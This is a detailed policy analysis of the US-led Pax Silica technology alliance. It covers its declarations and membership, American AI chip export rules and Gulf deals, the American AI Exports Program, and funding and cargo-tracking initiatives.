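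The bargain is in the ninth paragraph, where the signatories say they believe in reducing "coercive dependencies" and finding reliable suppliers, and that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. Carnegie Endowment (2026) interprets this as a reversal of the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, under which India could buy advanced chips only with a licence. The policy has changed, but the clause doesn't entitle India to anything, because the signatories promise only to try and the text doesn't define a trusted partner. Since American companies design most of the chips and many of the best models, the US government will largely decide who qualifies.

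The next passage has the firmest language. The signatories "understand the importance" of coordinating how they enforce their own policies to protect sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure from "countries or entities of concern". They also want to protect private investment from state-backed overcapacity and dumping. They intend to take "complementary actions as appropriate" against the non-market practices of third countries, and to cooperate on investment security, which includes screening foreign buyers. They seek to build and deploy only trusted networks, including fibre-optic cables and data centres, that countries of concern do not control. The text does not mention China or list any countries of concern.

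The declaration is not binding. Its operative verbs are "encourage", "support", "seek" and "intend". It never uses "shall", the word treaty drafters use for legal duties, and it has no procedure for settling disputes or leaving. The European Commission confirmed that the declaration is a political statement without legal force, according to a Euronews report cited in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). De Leeuw and Rezvani point out in *The Netherlands Is Sleepwalking into American AI Hegemony* (in Dutch) that the Dutch parliament did not have to approve the text, because it is a declaration and not a treaty.

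### The version on the Lithuanian government's site

The Lithuanian government's website carries a different text, also headed *Pax Silica Declaration*. Most sentences are identical, including the promise to try to provide access to the full stack. The Lithuanian copy is softer where the two differ in substance.

| Subject | December 2025 text | Text on the Lithuanian site |
|---|---|---|
| President Trump | Recalls his call for US-led economic alliances | No mention |
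| Dependencies to reduce | "coercive" | "excessive" |
| Overcapacity | "state-backed" | No mention of state backing |
| Enforcing members' own policies | "coordinating" | "cooperation" |
| Threats to technology and infrastructure | "countries or entities of concern" | No one specified |
| Non-market practices | Those "of third countries" | No country specified |
| Networks to build | "only trusted", and free from control by countries of concern | "trusted" |

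The word "only" probably matters most in practice. A government that signed the December text and then bought data-centre equipment from a Chinese supplier would act against its stated aim, at least if it regarded China as a country of concern. Under the Lithuanian text, it could build one trusted network and buy another from any supplier.

The change from "coercive" to the softer "excessive" also means the text could cover dependence on friendly suppliers, such as Europe's reliance on American cloud companies. "Coercive" implies a supplier that uses its position as a threat, as China did with rare earths. With "of third countries" removed, the clause on non-market practices could apply to subsidies inside the group.

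It is not clear which governments accepted which text. NE Global prints the stronger version as the text signed in December, so the founders very probably signed that one. The Lithuanian copy has no date or signatures and does not prove that Lithuania signed anything. Carnegie Endowment's analysis of India's accession quotes the clause on the full stack, which is the same in both versions, so it does not show which one India signed.

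The softer text may have been written for governments that wanted milder wording. This seems likelier than its being an early draft that American officials later sharpened, because a government has little reason to post an abandoned draft, and many European governments would find the missing phrases awkward to defend at home. If this guess is right, a government can belong to Pax Silica without having endorsed keeping countries of concern out of its networks.

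### Who joined, and when

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution*, a timeline from a Washington technology-policy think tank, correctly lists seven founding signatories, namely the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates took part in the first summit but signed later. But NE Global reports that they signed in December 2025, and the Elcano Royal Institute includes them among the nine countries that formed the alliance. These two accounts also differ on the date, with the Elcano Royal Institute giving 11 December and NE Global 12 December.

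Qatar and the UAE signed in January 2026. India followed in February, during the AI Impact Summit it hosted in New Delhi. Sweden's signature brought the number of signatories to eleven, the figure given in the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*.

The biggest increase in membership came with the second summit, in Washington in June. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that ten countries joined that week. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed on 23 June (Gore-Langton, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, 2026). Germany and Greece also announced they were taking part. Helberg told the Financial Times that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would join the same week, bringing the total to 24 countries. The European Commission announced its signature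 on behalf of the European Union on 25 June (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

| Date | New signatories of the founding declaration | Total |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | United States, United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia, Israel | 7 |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE | 9 |
| February 2026 | India | 10 |
| Before the June summit | Sweden, Finland, and apparently Norway and the Philippines | 14 |
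| June 2026 | Netherlands, Germany, Greece, Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan, Panama, two other countries, and the EU | 25 |

The last two rows are partly reconstructed. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) lists 20 member countries and the EU at the time of the summit, including Norway and the Philippines. Adding Chile and Panama, which Helberg expected to join, makes 22 countries. If his total of 24 was right, two are still unnamed. Lithuania is on neither list but could be one of them. The figures add up if 14 countries had signed before the summit and ten signed during it, with the EU as the 25th signatory.

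ITIF counted 25 signatories of the founding declaration by August 2026. De Leeuw and Rezvani give the same number in their article, which they wrote shortly before a Dutch parliamentary debate scheduled for 10 December, so membership seems unchanged since the summer. The figure of 35 that often appears in reports on the June summit is the number of countries that signed a separate statement on AI opportunity.

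The Commission signed for the EU as an institution, which does not make each of the 27 member states a signatory. France is not among the named members and has been one of the initiative's loudest critics. Tao relays a Euronews report in which French critics described the initiative as an attempt to "colonize Europe" and argued that it undermines the EU's efforts to rely less on foreign technology. The Commission, by contrast, presented its signature as a contribution to European technological sovereignty, shortly after adopting a package of measures with that aim, including a second Chips Act. The declaration does not prevent the EU from building its own chip industry, but whether the two policies are compatible will depend on what the US government later asks Europeans to buy or to stop selling.

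### Taiwan, Canada and other guests

Taiwan, Canada, the EU and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) attended the first summit as guests. The EU has since signed, but Taiwan and Canada are not on The National's June list of signatories.

Phoenix's *The Netherlands Formally Joins the US-Led "Pax Silica" Mechanism* (2026, in Chinese) describes Taiwan as a party that endorses the declaration without signing it, and Bean lists it separately from the 24 member countries. This arrangement connects Taiwan, where TSMC is based, to the group without asking other members to sign a joint text with a government that most of them do not formally recognise. It also means that Taiwan, which makes almost every leading AI chip, has formally accepted even less than Costa Rica has. This may make little difference in practice, because Washington can negotiate with Taipei directly and Taiwan loses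 no rights by not signing.

Canada has no such diplomatic obstacle. It was a guest in December 2025 but was not on the June list or among the ten governments that signed in San Francisco. The OECD is an international organisation with no chip industry, export licences or ports to coordinate.

### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026, at what the State Department called a Founders Retreat, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists them as the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the United Kingdom. These are the seven founders and the first three countries to join after them. No EU member signed, including Sweden, the next country to join.

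The new text builds on the clause in the founding declaration about protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Deccan Chronicle's *India, US, Eight Other Nations Sign Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the signatories agreed to treat this protection as a shared endeavour. They also spelled out what the two classes of assets include. An AI-generated news item on a Chinese financial site, Jinrongjie's *Ten Countries Including the US Sign the San Francisco Declaration* (2026, in Chinese), summarises the definitions:

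- **sensitive technologies** include software, materials and technical knowledge, along with the components, raw materials and means of production needed to make such products;
- **critical infrastructure** includes ports, transport, logistics networks, communications, energy systems and digital platforms.

These definitions cover much more than chips. A lithography machine counts as a means of production, and so might the special mirrors inside it. Helberg explains that one country may hold the technology for designing a chip, another the machines that make it, and a third the port it ships from. De Leeuw and Rezvani recall that when the Netherlands joined in June, he singled out the port of Rotterdam and the Dutch lithography supply chain. Each now falls into a category in the San Francisco text.

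The signatories also link economic security to national security and agree to work together against economic coercion, supply disruptions and non-market practices. As in the founding declaration, they do not name China. They plan five working groups, which Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) lists as follows:

1. policies that promote innovation;
2. adoption of advanced AI;
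3. supply-chain cooperation;
4. secure industrial hubs;
5. technology security and resilience.

The declaration imposes no immediate trade restrictions, as Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes. It also leaves open how governments will carry out its commitments. Its effect will depend largely on the fifth working group. The declaration will change little if the group's members only exchange warnings about theft and smuggling, but it would become the basis for a common policy of denying technology to China if they also agreed on which exports to refuse.

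Three days before the signing, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported on objections from some European governments. According to de Leeuw and Rezvani's account of that report, several governments feared that the new text would let Washington impose restrictions on its allies at will. The Netherlands has particular reason to worry, because ASML would be an obvious target.

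After the signing, news outlets reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission would sign within days. There is no evidence that they have. On 25 November, Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) still referred to the United States and nine partners. The Bureaucracy Times article, which came out on 3 December but carries a November dateline, lists the same ten. De Leeuw and Rezvani state that the Netherlands has not signed, though they expect it to soon.

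Chinese officials and state media object to Pax Silica. The day after the signing, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called AI the common wealth of humanity and criticised closed and exclusive "small circles". Science and Technology Daily, a state newspaper, accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the supply chain. "Small circle" is a poor description of a group with 25 signatories, including countries with very different political systems. The charge of exclusion is fairer, because the December text refers to countries of concern, which plainly implies that some suppliers will be kept out even if more countries join.

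### Is the loose form a weakness?

Bean mentions the complaint that Pax Silica lacks focus, and the group's texts support that complaint. The founding declaration covers everything from mineral refining to applications, and the five new working groups range from innovation policy to industrial hubs. Members also bring very different assets. Japan makes materials for chip factories, Qatar has gas and capital, and Panama has a canal. All 25 signatories seem very unlikely to agree on a single rule about exports of chipmaking tools, which only a few of them make. Separate working groups could help by letting each government concentrate on the ones that matter to it.

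Defenders of the loose form can point out that the number of signatories more than tripled between December 2025 and August 2026, and that governments could sign without first settling their disputes with Washington. Sjoerdsma signed for the Netherlands in the same week that he was in Washington lobbying against a bill that would let the United States block some of ASML's sales to China. Phoenix reports that he shared the American aim of keeping sensitive technology from leaking, but insisted that cooperation be voluntary and equal. A binding treaty on export controls would have forced the two governments to resolve the ASML question first, and the Dutch parliament would probably have had to vote on the result.

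A loose text also suits a hub-and-spoke structure, in which each member deals mainly with the United States. The declaration provides common language, and separate deals contain the details. For example, the United States and the Philippines are planning an industrial zone in the Philippines under the Pax Silica name, and they do not need the consent of other members such as Sweden. Separate deals let American officials vary what they offer each partner and what they ask for in return. The drawback for smaller members is that they negotiate alone. The Elcano Royal Institute argues that the United States regards a fragmented Europe as easier to manage, and that the lack of a coherent European chip policy weakens Europe's bargaining position. The events of June only partly support this. Several European governments signed individually, but the Commission also signed, which gives Europeans a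 common representative if they choose to use it.

In the joining condition set out earlier, a non-binding declaration keeps C, the cost of alignment, low, which helps explain why so many governments signed. But it does not reduce p, the chance that the lead state later withdraws access, because the United States has promised only to endeavour to provide that access. Members without a chokepoint of their own, such as Costa Rica, would gain most from a binding commitment but are least able to obtain one.

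The declaration's lack of legal force also affects the United States and the other members unequally. A member can ignore the declaration without breaking any law, but the United States can still put pressure on that member through its own export controls, and the bill that Sjoerdsma opposed would add to them. Pax Silica's text is voluntary, as Dutch officials say, but that would not protect ASML if Congress passed the bill.

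Ten of the 25 signatories immediately accepted the San Francisco Declaration, a more demanding text that Washington proposed, but none of the ten was an EU member. This fits the view that a stricter Pax Silica would have had fewer members. The evidence is thin, however, because the new declaration is less than three weeks old, and the Europeans may only be waiting for changes to the wording or for approval at home. If Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands sign the same text in the coming months, the argument that members will accept only vague commitments would look weaker.

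Another objection is that democratic control is weak because neither declaration is a treaty, so governments can take on political commitments with little debate at home. In the United States, a Senate committee has asked the State Department for a strategy covering Pax Silica, but Bureaucracy Times cautions that this request is not an enacted reporting requirement. In the Netherlands, de Leeuw and Rezvani found that members of parliament had mentioned the initiative only a few times and had not questioned it critically. They want the lower house to demand answers before the government signs the San Francisco text. Pax Silica is not on the agenda for the 10 December debate on digital autonomy.

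## Access to chips and AI systems as an incentive

In Pax Silica's founding declaration, governments promise only to try to give trusted partners access to AI technology. Actual access depends largely on the US Department of Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues export licences for advanced chips. The Biden administration planned to offer access on fixed, published terms. The Trump administration dropped that plan and has negotiated with governments one at a time, while promoting complete AI systems built mainly by American companies.

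### Tiers and caps under the AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. The rule sorted countries into three tiers:

- **Top tier:** buyers in the United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and the United Kingdom, faced almost no limits.
- **Middle tier:** most other countries, including India, Israel, Singapore and the Gulf states, could import chips up to a cap.
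- **Bottom tier:** China, Russia and most other countries under American arms embargoes could import almost none.

The cap limited each middle-tier country to importing computing power equal to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. The cap doubled if the country's government signed an agreement aligning its export controls and technology security with American policy. A buyer's orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year did not count towards the cap, so it would have made little difference to universities and ordinary businesses. Companies that met strict security standards could apply for much larger allowances. American cloud companies could build data centres in the middle tier, but could put no more than 7% of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country.

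*The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the rule as an attempt to balance control over advanced technology, promotion of American products and leverage for deals with other governments. The leverage was the doubled cap for middle-tier governments that adopted American policies. Each government could see the terms in advance, and they would have been the same for the whole tier.

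Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier Commerce announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. It argued that the rule would burden American companies with new requirements and had harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The complaint about status had some merit in Europe, where the rule put ten EU members in the top tier and the other 17, including Poland and Greece, in the middle one. The Bureau of Industry and Security took another 18 months to remove the rule from its regulations, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

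### Separate deals with the Gulf states

President Trump was touring the Gulf the week Commerce dropped the rule. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, reports that the United States reached a preliminary agreement to let the United Arab Emirates import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. The UAE also announced a joint AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use 5 gigawatts of power. Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt computing cluster, is the main project there, according to Hancock (2026) in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. The Abu Dhabi-backed company G42 is developing it with Nvidia and other American companies.

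The first large approvals for Gulf companies covered far fewer chips. On 19 November 2025, Commerce authorised G42 and Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. A GB300 is at least twice as fast as an H100, so G42's allowance alone still exceeded the Diffusion Rule's standard cap, which would have limited what the whole UAE could import over three years without a special arrangement. Earlier the same day, Humain had announced plans to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips.

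It is harder to establish how many chips have arrived, because official announcements count the chips that buyers may import. Humain's plans suggest it is still far from 600,000. In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced a programme to install about 27,000 chips, less than 5% of that number, starting in the last quarter of the year. Large-scale installation would follow from mid-2027. The war with Iran does not seem to have changed these plans. Nvidia's Ruth Berry said the company remained committed to the region (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*).

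The UAE obtained much better terms in July 2026, when BIS moved it into Country Group A:5, a category made up mostly of NATO members and other close allies. Countries in this group qualify for more exceptions from licensing. Freifeld notes that the UAE is the only one that does not belong to any of the multilateral export control regimes, and that Israel and Saudi Arabia are outside the group. But BIS kept its licence requirement for advanced chips going to the UAE and exempted only certain recipients:

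- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies;
- G42 and its affiliate Core42;
- listed American companies and their subsidiaries, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI.

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, still needs licences, but BIS has promised to view its applications favourably.

The Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) requires G42 and Core42 to become American companies by 6 April 2027 or apply for approval again. Their approval ends automatically on that date unless BIS acts, according to the law firm Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, already has a plan to become American, according to Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips* (2026). Doing so would let it keep its easy access to chips, though it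 would give up its Emirati nationality, at least on paper.

BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's part in the American and Israeli campaign against Iran, its efforts to protect sensitive technology, and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. None of these reasons concerns how the UAE regulates AI. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company. She also warned that technology could leak to China. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the exemption would end debates within the administration over individual licences. Ending those debates makes G42's access more dependable while the exemption lasts, but gives American officials fewer chances to stop a sale that worries them.

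Qatar's deal followed on 23 November 2026. The U.S. Department of Commerce agreed to authorise up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028, worth tens of billions of dollars, according to its *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI.) Up to 100,000 chips are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies run in Qatar. Commerce describes the deal's rules on physical security, remote access and customer checks as similar to the conditions in its earlier Gulf deals.

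| Country | Planned or promised | Approved | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | Hundreds of thousands of chips under the 2025 agreement | Up to 35,000 for G42 in 2025; no licence for listed recipients since July 2026 | Security rules; G42 and Core42 become American or reapply by April 2027 |
| Saudi Arabia | 600,000 chips, by Humain's plans | Up to 35,000 for Humain in 2025 | Security rules |
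| Qatar | Up to 300,000 chips through 2028 | Commerce has agreed to authorise the full number | Security rules; two-thirds of the total is for American operators |

The US government asks each country for something different, so other governments cannot tell from these deals what they would have to do to get the same terms. The Diffusion Rule made the conditions for access clear, though many governments disliked them.

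Deals of this kind also depend partly on the people who made them. A change of leadership at a chip company could slow their momentum, although deals that rest on agreements between governments would probably survive it. A bigger worry for Gulf governments is that Washington could become more reluctant to approve exports.

### The American AI Exports Program

A ministry or hospital cannot use chips without software and people to run them. The American AI Exports Program therefore promotes full-stack packages, which combine hardware, data services, models, security and applications. On 23 July 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14320 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to create the program. The department met the deadline by announcing the launch on 21 October, as Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program* describes. However, companies could not apply until April 2026,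 and Axios' *Trump's AI exports program moves to the next phase* (2026) describes a rollout marked by delays and some confusion. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed the program the American SI Exports Program.

Companies apply in groups, or consortia, each led by an American "anchor member". The first call was for "pre-set" consortia, which are standing teams that offer a package without needing a particular customer. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires every package to cover five layers:

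1. hardware and infrastructure, such as chips, servers, storage, networking and cloud services;
2. systems for preparing and labelling data;
3. AI models;
4. security for the models and systems;
5. applications for particular uses, such as health care, farming or public administration.

The Commerce Department presumes that a package's hardware is sufficiently American if at least 51% of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States, though a package below that threshold may still qualify. A model's owner normally has to be at least 51% American. However, an open-weight model from a South Korean developer, for example, could qualify if an American-owned company adapted, secured and supported it.

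The rules on Chinese content are stricter and apply to all "countries of concern", which Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) lists as China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. Companies that are headquartered in one of these countries or have a majority owner from one cannot be consortium members, subcontractors or local partners, and they cannot supply the data, security or application layers. The limits on models are tighter still, as Commerce will not accept a Chinese open-weight model even if an American company runs it, and no Chinese owner may control the company that owns a model.

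Hardware is a partial exception. A consortium has to disclose products from Chinese-controlled suppliers, but the call does not ban every Chinese part, probably because servers and networking equipment contain parts from many countries. All these limits apply to what American companies sell. A government that buys a package may still buy Chinese equipment for other projects, although Simpson Thacher warned that Washington could later make chip licences conditional on a break with Chinese AI.

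Foreign companies can also join a consortium. In exceptional cases, Commerce may let a foreign company supply most of the hardware or the models, but only in a package for its own country. This could appeal to a government that wants American chips but prefers to run its public services on a domestic developer's model.

The call was open from 1 April to 30 June 2026 and drew 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce had planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 working days and decide within another 60 days, by September at the latest, but it did not name the first 33 consortia until 16 November. These consortia have only 19 anchor members because several companies lead more than one, according to IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026). The anchor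 members include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake.

Salesforce's package is one example of what a buyer might get. *Salesforce is among 33 groups the US picked to export 'Super Intelligence'* (Stan, 2026) describes a system that runs on American cloud infrastructure, uses Salesforce's Informatica software to manage data, and lets customers run AI agents with models from Salesforce or other developers.

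### What designation gives, and the second route

American commercial diplomats will show the 33 packages to foreign governments and companies as a menu. A designated consortium may also receive:

- introductions to foreign officials and support in bidding for contracts;
- a place at promotional events;
- priority when BIS reviews its export licence applications;
- priority referral to the federal agencies that lend money or insure exports.

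Commerce promises at least one of these forms of support when officials consider it in the American interest. Designation does not guarantee a licence or a loan, or commit the government to lobbying for a particular bid. A referral only introduces a consortium to a lending agency, which applies its own criteria. Commerce can also help rival companies outside the programme.

Priority licence review may be the most valuable of these benefits, because Simpson Thacher mentions reports of long backlogs and many staff departures at the Commerce Department. But it only helps with sales that need a licence, and sales of American chips to most countries do not. A faster review could save months for a consortium selling chips to a Saudi company, but it would not help one selling to Kenya.

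The second route opened on 30 November 2026 for "on-demand" consortia, which companies form around a specific foreign deal. These consortia only have to supply the layers the deal requires. A country that already has data centres, for example, could buy models and security software without replacing its hardware. This suits more buyers than a complete system does, and it should let smaller specialist companies apply without finding partners for all five layers.

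### Would companies make these sales anyway?

Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argue that the administration should treat the programme as economic statecraft rather than use it to approve deals that companies would pursue anyway. If Microsoft would have won a contract without help, supporting it uses officials' time without gaining the United States any influence, even though officials could present the contract as a success.

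The rules allow this. A pre-set consortium does not have to name a buyer, Commerce does not score proposals by a fixed formula, and it can designate a package for any foreign market. Many of the chosen companies already have large foreign businesses. Salesforce, for instance, says its technology supports government work in more than 30 countries.

Other parts of the call partly address the criticism. Each applicant must identify its foreign competitors in the markets it wants to enter. Commerce also gives more weight to markets where American support could sway a buyer choosing between technology from the United States and technology from a country of concern. This is roughly the test Winter-Levy and Tawil would want, but Commerce counts it in an application's favor rather than requiring it.

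The US government argues that companies acting alone will not build enough of the world's AI on American technology. In the International Trade Administration's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says that promoting complete systems will strengthen the American economy and security and deepen ties with allies. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, describes the aim as sharing a "trusted, sovereign AI stack". The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made a similar argument in *American AI Exports Program* (2025), which presents the programme as a chance to cement the American lead over China.

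These claims have a reasonable commercial argument behind them. A small country's government may struggle to choose chips, data tools, models and security products that work together, and a package vetted by American officials would save it much of that work. Public loans or insurance could also help in countries where private lenders see too much risk. Neither advantage matters much to a rich buyer that already has several American companies competing for its business. The programme is therefore easier to justify in poorer countries than in the markets where sales are easiest.

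Commerce named the consortia less than three weeks ago, so there are no sales to judge yet. The on-demand route should produce better evidence than the menu, because each application concerns a real deal and officials can ask whether a Chinese company is bidding. But this route also makes the problem Winter-Levy and Tawil describe more likely, since companies can bring deals they have already largely negotiated.

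### Do Pax Silica members get better access?

Access is a club good only if members can get something that the lead state withholds from outsiders. For most of 2025 and 2026, American regulations nominally required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere, but BIS did not enforce this for most countries. It insisted on licences for countries in three groups, listed for national security concerns, missile technology or arms embargoes, though it exempted some close allies in those groups. Elsewhere, it required licences only for companies from embargoed countries, including China. Signing the Pax Silica declaration did not change whether BIS required a licence.

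In November 2026, BIS issued a new rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers more likely than other countries to let chips reach unauthorised buyers. Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* that sellers with orders under way have 90 days to obtain the licences. American companies that report what they import are exempt, so Microsoft could equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence, while a Singaporean company would need one.

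The timing was awkward for Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, because it signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November and BIS announced the rule the next day. That month, Commerce also blacklisted seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, including a Singaporean subsidiary of China's Alibaba, over the risk that they would divert chips, according to Telecompaper's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary in chip crackdown*.

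| Country | Signed the founding declaration? | Does a local company need a licence for advanced chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, South Korea, UK, India | Yes | No |
| UAE | Yes | Yes, except G42 and Core42 |
| Qatar | Yes | Yes, under the November 2026 deal |
| Singapore | Yes | Yes |
| France, Canada, Kenya | No, though the EU has signed as an institution | No |
| Saudi Arabia | No | Yes |
| Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | No | Yes |

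Signing makes little difference to a country's access to chips. French and Japanese companies can buy the same chips without a licence, although only Japan has signed. Singapore has signed but faces the same new requirement as Malaysia, which has not. Kazakhstan, which joined in June, has long been in the national security group, so its companies probably need licences too unless BIS has moved it. American models are even more widely available than chips, because their developers sell access over the internet in most of the world.

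There is some evidence from the Gulf that signing Pax Silica helps. The UAE and Qatar signed in January 2026 and have since received better terms, while Saudi Arabia has not signed and its best-known approval dates from 2025. But BIS did not mention Pax Silica among its reasons for favouring the UAE, and the UAE's investments and its help against Iran are enough to explain the decision. Qatar's deal followed an economic partnership that Trump negotiated in May 2025. Signing may have shown goodwill that made these negotiations easier, but its effect cannot be separated from that of everything else the two governments offered.

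Membership could still help in a shortage if members received scarce chips first, as the Elcano Royal Institute expects. But no member has a written right to this priority, and nobody has yet seen how Washington would divide the supply. In the joining condition set out earlier, the extra access from signing is therefore close to zero today for most countries, and what a government can get in a separate deal matters far more.

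The United States could make membership more valuable by exempting members from existing restrictions, without restricting sales to more outsiders. The new licence rule offers an obvious opportunity, since Singapore is the only one of the five countries known to have signed either declaration. An exemption would give Malaysia and Brazil a concrete reason to join. But it would also weaken the rule if chips are being smuggled through Singapore, which is presumably why BIS included a founding member. BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 18 January 2027.

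## Funds, trade corridors and training as incentives

Signing the Pax Silica declaration does little for a country's access to chips, but the US government has offered members investment money, faster customs clearance and technical training. Most of these offers are still plans. Headlines about Pax Silica usually report the sum that officials announce. Before a recipient can spend that money, Congress has to appropriate it in a spending law and an agency has to award it.

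### The Pax Silica Fund

On 23 March 2026, Helberg said that the United States would put $250 million into an investment consortium for energy and critical minerals, according to Bloomberg Government's *US to Put $250 Million Toward Supply Chain Investment Fund* (2026). He also named Japan's SoftBank, Singapore's Temasek and Abu Dhabi's state-owned investor Mubadala as participants. Three days later, the State Department announced the Pax Silica Fund to support mineral extraction and processing, infrastructure and factories. The department said it "intends, working with Congress, to allocate" the $250 million in foreign assistance, according to Lokmat Times' *US State Department launches new USD 250 million Pax Silica Fund*.

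Bureaucracy Times searched public records and could not find how much of this money Congress has appropriated, or how much the department has awarded or spent. Some of it may not be new, because the State Department says the Fund includes money already appropriated for its International Technology Security and Innovation Fund, which Congress created in the CHIPS Act of 2022.

Helberg spoke of bringing together investors with as much as $1 trillion in assets under management, and Techstrong IT's *Trump Administration Eyes $4 Trillion Global Investment Fund to Shield Supply Chains* describes a consortium with $4 trillion in funding. Neither figure is a pledge to Pax Silica, because assets under management include everything an investor looks after, most of it already in other companies, property and bonds. If investors with $1 trillion put in a tenth of one percent, they would contribute $1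 billion, four times the American contribution.

Public money can make a project more attractive to such investors by paying for part of it, such as site preparation or some of the construction. Jeremy Lewin, who runs foreign assistance at the State Department, described this method at an April 2026 event recorded in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A New Wave of Foreign Assistance*. A hypothetical refinery that costs $100 million and earns $8 million a year returns 8%. If a grant covers $20 million, private investors put in $80 million and earn 10%. Lewin added that his department can take more risk than the US government's development bank because it does not look for a conventional financial return.

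### One container on the "Silicon Highway"

The Fund's most detailed project is a cargo-tracking system that Helberg calls Pax Pass. Jewish Insider's *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026) reports that he announced it at the June 2026 summit with a $50 million American commitment. PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026) quotes an August statement in which the department said only that it "seeks to commit up to $50 million". Bean writes that the request to Congress was for $50 billion, which must be an error. The State Department's funding notice, *Pax Silica Artificial Intelligence Assistance Project* (2026), offers about $50 million in total, "pending availability of funds". That money would come from the Pax Silica Fund, so it should not be added to the $250 million.

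The notice invites American companies, non-profits and universities to build a "Silicon Highway", a route on which customs officers can check where AI-related goods came from and who has handled them. The pilot is in Panama, whose canal carries about 3% of the world's maritime trade. Helberg told Bloomberg that he chose Panama after a visit in May, because its government was interested.

Nobody has built the system yet, but the notice describes its parts well enough to follow an imaginary container of AI servers from South Korea through a Panamanian port to the east coast of the United States:

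1. **Filing the data.** The shipper and importer submit the security filing and cargo manifest that US customs already requires, which identify the goods, the seller and the buyer. They can add optional documents such as the commercial invoice.
2. **Inspecting the cargo.** A freight facility takes X-ray images and detailed photographs. AI models compare these with the paperwork and look for the wrong goods, the wrong quantity or an unexpected density.
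3. **Signing the record.** Each handover between the freight facility and the destination port goes into a log as an entry with a cryptographic signature.
4. **Scoring the risk.** The system combines the filings, images and log, flags anomalies and gives customs, tax and port authorities a risk score.
5. **Clearing customs.** Shippers whose goods pass can join a registry of trusted shippers, and customs authorities in participating countries process their cargo in a "Fast Lane".

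To add a cryptographic signature, the freight company uses a private key to compute a code from the text of its entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the code fits the text. If someone later changes "400 servers" to "300 servers", the check fails. But if the company signs a false entry, the signature is still valid. The X-rays and photographs are meant to catch false entries, but they only help if the AI models can distinguish a server full of advanced chips from one full of older chips.

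The time saved will depend heavily on how many customs authorities take part. A container that stays on its ship through the canal needs little from Panamanian customs, so the pilot should help most with cargo that is unloaded and then stored or moved to another ship. The gain would be larger if the destination country accepted checks made earlier in the journey. The State Department expects to choose more countries about 12 months into the project if the pilot succeeds, according to its *Questions and Answers* (2026) for applicants.

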